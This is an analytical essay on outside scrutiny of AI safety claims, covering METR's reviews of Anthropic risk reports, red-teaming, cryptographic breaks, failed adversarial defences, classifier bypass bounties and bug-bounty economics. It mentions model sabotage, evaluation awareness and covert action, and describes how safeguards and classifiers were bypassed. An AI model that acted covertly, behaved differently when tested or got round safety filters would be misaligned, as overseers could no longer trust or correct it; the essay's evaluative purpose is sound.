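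METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the report's main conclusion. After Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, METR dropped two of its eight significant issues and six of its 15 minor ones. For example, Anthropic had originally assumed that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, and METR had pointed out that they could also arise in other stages of training. METR no longer had any significant issue with that part of the revised argument, but it still had doubts about the alignment tests and the survey.

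METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR recommends reading its review of the original version. Someone who read only the later review would underestimate how much was wrong with the report Anthropic first sent.

### The staff survey, May 2026

The same survey was central to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The section argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument had four steps:

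1. None of the 16 employees surveyed believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months.
2. The model was therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for research in other fields, so the model wasn't close to automating those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

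Anthropic relied on a survey because its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show that the models lacked an ability. METR saw the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with participants, and some results from internal monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up.

Step 1 misreported the survey. Three of the 16 participants had first said that a drop-in replacement was likely within three months, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Four then put the chance below 50%, but the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as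 a no. METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to no. It learned otherwise only from correspondence with Anthropic.

Anthropic had also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have noticed if someone had misread the question in a way that implied less. In Emerson's experiment, journal reviewers similarly searched harder for mistakes when they were less likely to favour the result. METR treated Anthropic's one-sided follow-up as a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

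METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even a unanimous survey could not have shown that the chance was very low. The result would have been the same whether 16 people each put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees were told that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's policy called for stricter precautions. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

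METR also considered 16 responses too few. If one in ten employees believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them 19% of the time. But METR called this a minor issue, which seems right, because a larger sample would only measure employees' beliefs more precisely, and those beliefs could all be wrong. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. It was especially sceptical that they could judge the upper limit of a model they had hardly used.

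The later steps had problems too. A model could be dangerous without fully automating AI research. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields. METR thought this claim was probably true but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of how well AI performs in each field.

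### Why a bad argument can have a true conclusion

METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It still accepted the conclusion because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in the key fields, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated one of those fields.

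A reviewer judges an argument by how well its evidence supports the conclusion, but can use any evidence to judge the conclusion itself. If Larch's developer miscounts the crashes, the safety case fails, even if the safety claim is true because Larch knows too little biology to help anyone make a weapon. METR's objections to the survey weakened Anthropic's argument but did not show that its conclusion was false.

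The difference between a true conclusion and a well-supported one matters most before a release. Months of harmless public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model, and it won't have similar evidence when it decides whether to release the next one. If the company used the same survey again, employees might give the same reassuring answers about a model that could automate research. A reviewer who reports only that the conclusion is true would do nothing to fix the survey.

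METR's grading system makes this easy to overlook. METR calls an issue critical only if it's severe enough to make METR likely to disagree with the report's main conclusion. An argument can therefore be inadequate without having any critical issues, if METR has other reasons to believe the conclusion. METR reported no critical issues in the three reviews, but said that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues in the May review critical if the answers weren't good enough.

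| Report | Significant issues, before and after revision | Minor issues, before and after revision | Did METR agree with the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 | Yes |
| Automated research section | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | Yes, because of other evidence |

The counts are only a rough guide to what Anthropic fixed. Some of the issues in METR's final review of the pilot were new, and the last row's "after" figures assume two small changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was to disclose the missing answer and specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but neither change would repair the argument.

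An earlier review can change the tests as well as the report's wording, because a developer can respond to an objection to its method by running a better test. METR also reviewed OpenAI's method for testing its gpt-oss models in 2025.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. Nobody has measured how often METR would agree with a false conclusion, so it is hard to know how reassuring this is. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the conclusions were right, because even if the risk were 5%, there would usually be no catastrophe.

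A reviewer can also assess the risk directly instead of starting from a developer's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did this for AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer who chooses the questions is less likely to miss a hazard that the developer left off its list, but has to do more of the work and still needs the developer's evidence.

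### Reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, a position similar to one METR had taken before.

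Anthropic's August report acknowledges some of the doubts METR had raised before. Its list of limitations includes the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common, and that its models are better at acting covertly, than Anthropic believes. METR's earlier reviews may have prompted this, although Anthropic's own researchers were studying the same problems.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5 and drew on extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. These judgements are compatible because a useful early warning comes while the risk is still low.

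This disagreement matters more than a dispute about survey wording. Anthropic said in its February report that it would need to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. If a later model has already crossed a warning threshold, a short argument that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous is harder to defend.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning on this question. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but it said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another expert might have read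 it differently. METR has had more material to read since October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Anthropic invited METR to review its reports and answered METR's questions, so these reviews may show outside scrutiny at its most effective. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked more broadly for public evidence of what companies did after outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

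Because many findings don't call for a response, the researchers narrowed them to 211 adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under AI companies' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 of those 179 (86%).

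A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings had a response that met these criteria, but this doesn't mean that companies ignored the other 154.

For example, METR recommended in March 2026 that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to closer to 100%. The change would not count if Anthropic made it without announcing it, or announced it without crediting METR. Companies can have good reasons to keep quiet, because a detailed account of a fix may help attackers find a weakness that older versions may still have. It also isn't obvious whom to credit when several people report the same problem or the company's own staff already know about it. A company might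 also investigate a finding and correctly conclude that it's wrong.

The definition also excludes most of the changes known to have come from METR's reviews. When Anthropic corrects a claim about its training or rewrites a weak argument, its risk report becomes more accurate, but the model and its safeguards stay the same. A response can also meet the definition but fail, for example if a company announces a new filter that attackers bypass the following week.

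The share of significant findings that led to a suitable response could therefore be anywhere from about 14% to nearly 100%, and the public record doesn't narrow that range much. I would be surprised by either extreme. The 14% figure is stronger evidence about accountability, because for most of these findings outsiders can't confirm that the company did anything specific about the problem.

The record is slightly clearer for governments. The researchers documented that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one of these cases involved binding action. Companies were therefore almost always free to decide whether to respond.

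## When does attacking a system reveal more than reading the case for it?

METR's objections to the staff survey did not overturn Anthropic's conclusion. A working attack can show that a conclusion is false, because it is a counterexample to the claim itself. Suppose Larch's developer had claimed that nobody could get a usable recipe through the public app. If one member of a red team got one, that would disprove the claim, even if nobody had yet found the mistake in the safety case.

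A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. If a red team spends two weeks attacking Larch and finds nothing, this shows only that those people, with the access they had, did not succeed in that time.

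A successful attack refutes a safety claim only if the claim rules that attack out. If the red team got its recipe from a copy of Larch with the classifier switched off, that wouldn't refute the claim about the public app. The claim is also about a probability, and the developer already admits that 12 of 2,000 dangerous requests got through, so a thirteenth would change little. Because the claim is about novices, a biochemist's success wouldn't be a counterexample either, though it would be a good reason to ask whether a novice could copy the biochemist.

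Counting failed attempts rarely provides enough evidence for the claims that developers make. Suppose 100 novices each spend a day on Larch and all fail. If they are a random sample of the people who would try, as many as 3% of such people could still succeed. If 1,000 people try during the six months that the claim covers, each person's chance of success must be below one in a million to keep the total risk below 1 in 1,000. Establishing that would take about 3 million novices, all of whom failed. It is cheaper to test a few experts. If biochemists who know exactly how the classifier works get nothing useful in a month, novices probably won't either.

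### Rainbow and SIKE

Cryptography has the strongest record of attacks finding flaws that readers missed, partly because anyone can check whether a recovered key decrypts the message.

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) reports that designers submitted 82 schemes, of which NIST accepted 69 and posted them online for anyone to examine. NIST encouraged the designers to prove their schemes secure but didn't require it. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts 20 of the 69 as broken by outsiders during the first round, which ended in January 2019. NIST cut the field to 26 and then, in July 2020, to 15.

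Rainbow, proposed in 2005, was one of three finalists for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Beullens (2022) writes in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that research on attacking it seemed to have settled down after 2008, until the contest gave people a reason to try again. One new result led the Rainbow team to enlarge the scheme's parameters slightly. After another, the team argued that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements. Then Beullens found an attack that recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

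The laptop attack worked on the smallest version of Rainbow from the contest's second round. Beullens estimated that breaking the enlarged third-round version would take 256 times as much effort, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. That was still far below the minimum NIST required, and NIST dropped Rainbow in July 2022. The 53 hours also exclude the time needed to devise the attack. Anyone who spent a weekend attacking Rainbow in 2015 would almost certainly have failed, because nobody had yet thought of this method.

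SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, lasted slightly longer in the contest. The protocol behind it dates from 2011, and on July 5, 2022, NIST advanced it to a fourth round, calling it promising but still relatively new. On July 30, a user of NIST's public forum posted news of an attack by Castryck and Decru, two researchers in Leuven (Doge Protocol, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, 2022). Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. Two days later, Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that the attack broke the larger versions in about 2, 8 and 20 hours, and that the program solved a Microsoft challenge worth $50,000 in under five minutes. By April 2023, Castryck and Decru had cut the time for the largest version to 3 hours and 15 minutes (*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, 2023).

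NIST's July report discussed a feature of the protocol that researchers had already used to weaken some variants of it, and concluded that this did not affect SIKE itself. The successful attack exploited the same feature and drew on a theorem that had been available since 1997. Experts had found a reason for doubt years earlier by reading, but it took an attack to show that SIKE was insecure.

NIST's contest exposed both schemes before they became standards, as an open contest is meant to. But Bernstein notes that a selection process that skips publicly broken schemes will always seem to have a perfect record at the moment of selection. SIKE, for example, was publicly broken less than four weeks after it was put on a list selected this way.

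### A proof with a gap in it

OCB2 is an encryption method meant both to keep a message secret and to reveal tampering. It had a mathematical proof of security, which is about as strong as a written safety argument can get. Its designer published it in 2004, and in 2009 it became one of six methods in an international standard, according to Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*.

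*Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) reports that researchers had studied OCB2 extensively and widely believed it secure because of its proof. It then shows that an attacker could forge messages that the recipient would accept as genuine. These attacks left the secrecy of messages intact, but Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) broke secrecy too, in a longer paper with the same title.

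The proof for OCB2 went wrong where two parts of the design met. OCB2 relies on a component that is secure only if the surrounding design follows certain technical restrictions, which OCB2 did not always do. The component's guarantee was sound, but it didn't cover every way OCB2 used the component. Larch's safety case has a similar weakness, because it applies a leak rate measured on blunt requests to every request anyone might send.

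A careful reader could have found the mismatch by checking OCB2 against the component's restrictions, but apparently nobody did for 14 years. Even if somebody had, OCB2 might still have been secure for some other reason. Inoue and Minematsu ruled that out by running their attacks on OCB2's reference code.

| Scheme | Published | Status when broken | Years until a practical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
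| Rainbow | 2005 | One of three finalists for signatures | 17 |
| SIKE | 2011 (underlying protocol) | Just advanced to the fourth round | 11 |
| OCB2 | 2004 | In an international standard for nine years | 14 |

A useful lesson from this table is that the years a scheme survives count only if people spend them attacking it. The problem behind NTRU, an encryption scheme from 1996, had withstood decades of advances in the relevant attacks, which gave NIST confidence. Rainbow saw much less attack work after 2008, so surviving those years was weaker evidence of its security. The table could also be read as showing that surviving attack means nothing, as in a model Bernstein describes where every scheme will eventually be broken. That reading is less useful because it is hard to see how to test the model, since its supporters can explain any unbroken scheme by saying that nobody has tried for long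 enough.

Cryptographers now plan to spend a lot of effort attacking proposed schemes. NIST started another contest for signature schemes in 2022, and its second round alone included 18 months of public attacks before nine candidates advanced in May 2026 (Quantum Computing Report, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*). METR, by comparison, drafted its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in two weeks.

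### Defences that passed the wrong test

Machine learning has a shorter but worse record. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, can mislabel a picture because of changes too small for a person to notice. Many researchers have proposed defences against such changes, tested them and published the results in peer-reviewed papers.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the model. Athalye and colleagues defeated six completely and one partially under the conditions each paper had set, but couldn't weaken the claims of the other two papers. They left out two further defences with mathematical guarantees and one with a narrower claim.

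The original authors had tested their defences, in some cases against several attacks. But the standard attacks use information from the model to find the changes that would do the most damage, and seven of the nine defences disrupted that information. The attacks then failed even though the harmful changes were still there, and the authors took this as a sign that the defence worked.

One team had tested its model only against a single-step attack, and a more thorough attack cut the model's accuracy to zero. Another team's strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. The team had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues then brought accuracy down to 0%. A third team combined a new technique with an established training method and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The true figure was 30% or less, lower than the about 50% that the training method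 achieved alone.

A reader could have become suspicious of the third paper without attacking anything, because it also reported that an attacker who couldn't see inside the defended model reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows less shouldn't do better than one who knows more, so the 80% probably meant that the better-informed attack was badly designed. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of this sort, and cautioned that the list might not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers started to treat the list as a sufficient test anyway. They argue that a defence can show none of the five signs and still have the problem.

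Testing did improve. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of papers that tried an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from three leading conferences. They chose them for variety rather than at random, but didn't drop any that proved hard to beat. If one in five such defences were sound, thirteen chosen at random would all fail only about one time in eighteen.

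Many of the original teams had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. This is weak evidence that a defence works, because a team that knows an attack can build a defence around it, perhaps without meaning to. Teams also have little reason to keep attacking their own defence once it seems to hold. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the teams had tried, and used only well-known tools. All but one of the teams agreed that the attacks had worked, and the other didn't reply.

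Defences for language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that several of them offered essentially no protection against adaptive attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) says that adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing AI agents is still limited in scope.

Larch's 2,000 requests are also a fixed set of attacks. The developer's staff wrote them, and if the same staff tuned the classifier until it blocked nearly all of them, the 0.6% leak rate mostly measures how well they tuned it to those requests.

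### Is AI red-teaming a show of security?

Governments and companies have relied heavily on red-teaming. A 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises, including ones by OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what counts as success. They argue that treating it as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures people.

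Their best evidence concerns red-teaming with vague instructions and little time. Members of the public and paid crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Expert teams had more freedom, and two companies reported red-teaming for six or seven months before release. A reader who learns only that a company "red-teamed the model" can't tell which kind of testing took place.

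Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually can't enforce it.

People may also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Everybody could agree that SIKE was broken, but if a red team says it got offensive text out of a chatbot, somebody has to decide whether the text was offensive enough to count. In 69 of the 104 papers, the only harms considered were ones that reasonable people might define differently, such as hate speech. Only 19 papers dealt solely with harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data.

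Feffer and colleagues offer a good reply to the harshest reading of their paper. All six red-teaming exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Vague instructions can also help, because they don't steer people towards the problems the organiser already has in mind. And companies may have done more rigorous work in private, since the six exercises are the ones they chose to make public.

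In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledged the scepticism about red-teaming. The paper argues for imitating real attacks on whole products instead of only testing the model, and sets out a scheme for describing who might attack and what harm could follow. This answers part of the complaint about vague goals. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming has become too narrowly technical and should be a broader exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution fits the problem, which is almost the opposite of Feffer and colleagues' complaint.

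The criticism undermines failed attacks much more than successful ones. If a badly organised red team with no written goals gets a working recipe from Larch, the recipe still works. But if the same team finds nothing, its report is nearly useless, because nobody can tell how hard it looked or where. Red-teaming can therefore be useful for finding flaws but a poor basis for claiming there are none.

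### What a red-team report has to disclose

Before "we found no failure" can count as evidence, readers need to know how likely this red team was to find a failure if there was one. A report should therefore include at least the following:

- Time, in hours per person, along with the computing power and money spent. A long calendar period can hide very little work.
- Skill, including whether anyone on the team had beaten a similar system before, and whether they worked for the developer.
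- Access. Readers need to know which version the team attacked, which safeguards were on, and whether the team could see how the safeguards worked or only the answers that came back.
- The stopping rule. A team that stops when its money runs out provides different evidence from one that stops when it has run out of ideas.
- Every attempt, including the ones that failed or only partly worked, and any kind of harm that the team knowingly left untested.

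Feffer and colleagues say that a red team's report should disclose at least the resources used, how well the team met goals set beforehand, the fixes that followed and any other tests of the same system. Without goals set beforehand, a developer can decide afterwards that what the team achieved wasn't a real failure.

The list of failed attempts is the item people most often leave out. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is one reason so many teams tested their defences badly. Earlier papers had shown only the attack that finally worked, so readers never learned how its inventors found it or what they tried first. A full list would also show when a team had tried forty versions of the same attack.

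A failed attack is weaker evidence of safety when the attacker's attempts were limited. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* states that its attackers could query a defended agent for up to 10 rounds. That limit isn't a problem if the attackers succeed, but if they fail, a real attacker could keep trying. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence hasn't become more secure if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

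A useful report on Larch might state that four people, two of them virologists, spent 600 hours attacking the public app between March 2 and March 27. They could read the classifier's rules but not its training data. They tried 31 approaches in six languages, three of which produced partial answers, and stopped because their contract ended. They didn't test file uploads. A reader could then judge that a novice with a few weekends is unlikely to do better, and that the risk from uploads is still unknown.

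Such a report goes out of date when the system changes. If the developer fixes the weakness behind the three partial answers, the old results don't show that the fix works. Athalye and colleagues recommend a new attack by people who know about the change. Rainbow's designers enlarged its parameters after earlier results, and the new version still fell short.

### Errors that an attack can't reveal

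A red team tests the system, so it won't notice mistakes in the safety case. It could attack Larch for a year without learning that a script had counted 20 crashes as blocks. It also can't settle whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone make a biological weapon is acceptable.

A successful attack doesn't show how often the same failure would happen in ordinary use. One recipe obtained after 600 hours of expert work proves that failure is possible, but Larch's developer would still need other evidence to estimate how many novices would obtain one. Some harms also aren't single failures, such as the problems Feffer and colleagues mention that can arise when many organisations depend on the same few models. No amount of probing one chatbot would uncover those.

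Attackers can also test the wrong version of a system. Bernstein points out on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that security failures often come from software problems that aren't visible in the specification. In NIST's contest, for example, FrodoKEM's design had held up well, but around the start of the third round researchers found an attack on its software, and the designers then fixed the software. An AI developer would make the equivalent mistake by attacking a model in a test environment and then releasing it with different tools and a different filter.

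The most serious gap is a hazard that nobody thought to include, such as access to the models through human feedback platforms where Anthropic's classifiers weren't running. A colleague with a list of everyone who could reach the models might have noticed this in an afternoon.

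## Do bounties find what appointed reviewers miss?

A bounty lets a developer hear from people it would never have thought to hire. For example, a contractor who can reach Larch without its classifier could report that gap. Whether the contractor would be paid depends on the bounty's rules, and companies worked out most of those rules for software.

### How a bounty works

Netscape, which made an early web browser, started a forerunner of today's bounties in 1995, according to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021). Google, Intel, Facebook and Microsoft have since run bounties.

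The organiser first publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw that qualify. Larch's developer might offer $20,000 for a method that gets useful answers to ten dangerous questions through the public app. The rules also define what counts as proof. For software this is usually a set of steps that makes the program fail on someone else's computer, and for Larch it would be a method that the developer's staff can repeat. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets the reward.

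Somebody then has to decide which reports are real and how serious they are, a step known as triage. The open-source project curl, whose software moves data across the internet, ran a bounty for more than six years and received almost 600 reports. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project handled them. Each report arrived through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties, and only the reporter and curl's seven-person security team could see it. Someone usually replied within an hour. The team then spent between a few hours and several days on each report, and dismissed most of them. If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on its severity and worked out a fix before telling the public.

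### What bounties cost and find

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox web browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Cost per bounty | about $1,160 | about $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

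Each programme cost about $190,000 a year. An employee paid the same amount would have had to find 167 flaws a year in Chrome, or about three a week, to match the bounty programme. SecurityWeek reports that the study found bounties to be from two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts. The costs seem to cover only the rewards. If so, including the wages of the people who sorted the reports would narrow that gap. Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found that bounties were cost-effective, but their data are proprietary and Ng worked at HackerOne, which profits from bounties.

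The browsers' own developers had not found any of the flaws in the table before outsiders reported them, so these bounties did find flaws that appointed reviewers had missed, at least up to then. But about three quarters of the patched flaws were found outside the bounties, so neither company could have relied on its bounty alone.

The prices also date from when people did most of the searching. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The Firefox bounty had averaged two to three flaws every two weeks.

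### Why a crowd finds more, and why it drifts away

Suppose Larch's filter has an obscure weakness that any one bounty hunter has a 2% chance of finding and a single appointed reviewer has a 30% chance of finding. If a hundred hunters work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, far higher than the reviewer's.

A second hundred hunters would raise the probability only to 98%. With the same $20,000 prize, the average hunter's expected reward would fall from about $173 to $98. Once the easy flaws have been found, hunters have reason to move on to a newer bounty. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied how these incentives affect participation and discovery in real programmes. Finifter and colleagues found that people who earned a reward from either browser had most commonly earned only one. That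 fits a large crowd with varied skills, though a few prolific hunters may still have found a large share of the flaws.

The 87% figure depends on the hunters failing independently. If they all use the same AI model to examine Larch, a hundred of them may find little more than one would. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that nearly every security report curl receives now involves AI, and that the project easily gets very detailed duplicates that people working without AI wouldn't have produced.

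### Bounties on AI safeguards

Anthropic has invited both selected participants and the public to attack its constitutional classifiers, filters that apply written rules about what a model may discuss. The selected participants attacked a prototype, and none found a universal bypass, a single method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports thousands of hours of red-teaming in its full title. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a later version, and someone found a universal bypass.

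The invited group and the open crowd attacked different versions of the filter. The prototype given to the invited group refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The later version was more permissive, so it may have been easier to beat. Anthropic would have had to give both groups the same version to learn whether the open crowd found something the invited group had missed.

A bounty also has to define what counts as a bypass. Under the grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers*, an answer must cover a minimum number of topics from a prepared list, and the grader also checks whether it is technically sound and offers concrete steps. An incomplete answer can still earn credit if it makes significant progress. These criteria can conflict, for instance when an answer covers few topics but gets the hardest one right. A bounty needs to settle such cases in advance, because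 the hunter wants the answer to count and the developer probably doesn't.

OpenAI has also offered bounties for flaws in its biology safeguards and for other safety flaws. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) used both outside attackers and appointed testers on a newer generation of Anthropic's classifiers. HackerOne supported the human red-teaming, and the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions.

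A bounty for bypasses rewards hunters for finding flaws that are easy to demonstrate. Suppose a hunter with a free week can either attack Larch's filter, with a 10% chance of success, or look for groups of people whom the safety case overlooked, with a 20% chance. The developer pays $20,000 for each accepted finding. Its judges accept every working bypass but only one in four claims about missing hazards, because those are easier to dispute. The attack is worth $2,000 on average and the search $1,000, so a sensible hunter will attack the filter, even though missing hazards are easier to find and may be more dangerous.

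### Paying for errors in research

The ERROR project at the University of Bern pays reviewers to look for mistakes in written work, which is closer to what a safety case would need. They examine influential papers along with their data and code. According to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, they receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are, with more for a major correction or a retraction. A reviewer who finds nothing receives at least $285, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*.

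Most software bounties don't pay that minimum. If a reviewer earns something for a clean report, somebody has at least looked. An unclaimed software bounty, like any failed attack, might mean that the product is sound or that nobody tried hard to find a flaw.

ERROR pays authors too if their work proves reliable. It needs their cooperation because only they can supply the data and code. The papers it checks are probably better than average, since authors who suspect a serious mistake in their work have a reason to decline.

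The project began with 250,000 francs for four years and a plan to check over a hundred papers. That is at most 2,500 francs per paper, including payments to authors and any running costs, so the budget is enough only if few papers need a retraction. According to Elson, Hussey and colleagues in *ERЯOR*, the project aims to estimate how common different errors are and whether finding them is worth the cost. They list what a cost-benefit analysis of a larger programme will have to include, such as grants awarded to build on flawed research, but they report neither a cost-benefit ratio nor a detection rate.

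*Bug Bounty Program* describes a smaller attempt by Arslan, one of Elson's collaborators. An anonymous form for reporting errors in Arslan's papers brought in only one submission, but it was a good one and led to a published correction. Arslan then put half of a fellowship grant into rewards.

### When reports outrun the people who check them

curl closed its bounty on February 1, 2026, after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. LWN describes what Stenberg had tried first. A form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

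If AI can write a report for ten cents and the report has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, the sender makes an average profit of almost $10, however many days the security team wastes on it.

By April the worthless reports had largely stopped. Stenberg wrote that 15–16% of reports were now confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and that many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Ending the rewards may have deterred people who only wanted the money, but the models had also improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities on one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

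Better reports didn't mean less work. In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four reports a week, and by April about twice as many. At a confirmation rate of 15%, about one of those seven weekly reports is a real vulnerability. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. Many of the flaws that AI finds require combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, but someone still has to work that out. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, partly so that more people can help. Reports keep arriving even though curl's disclosure policy now says that the project never pays for them.

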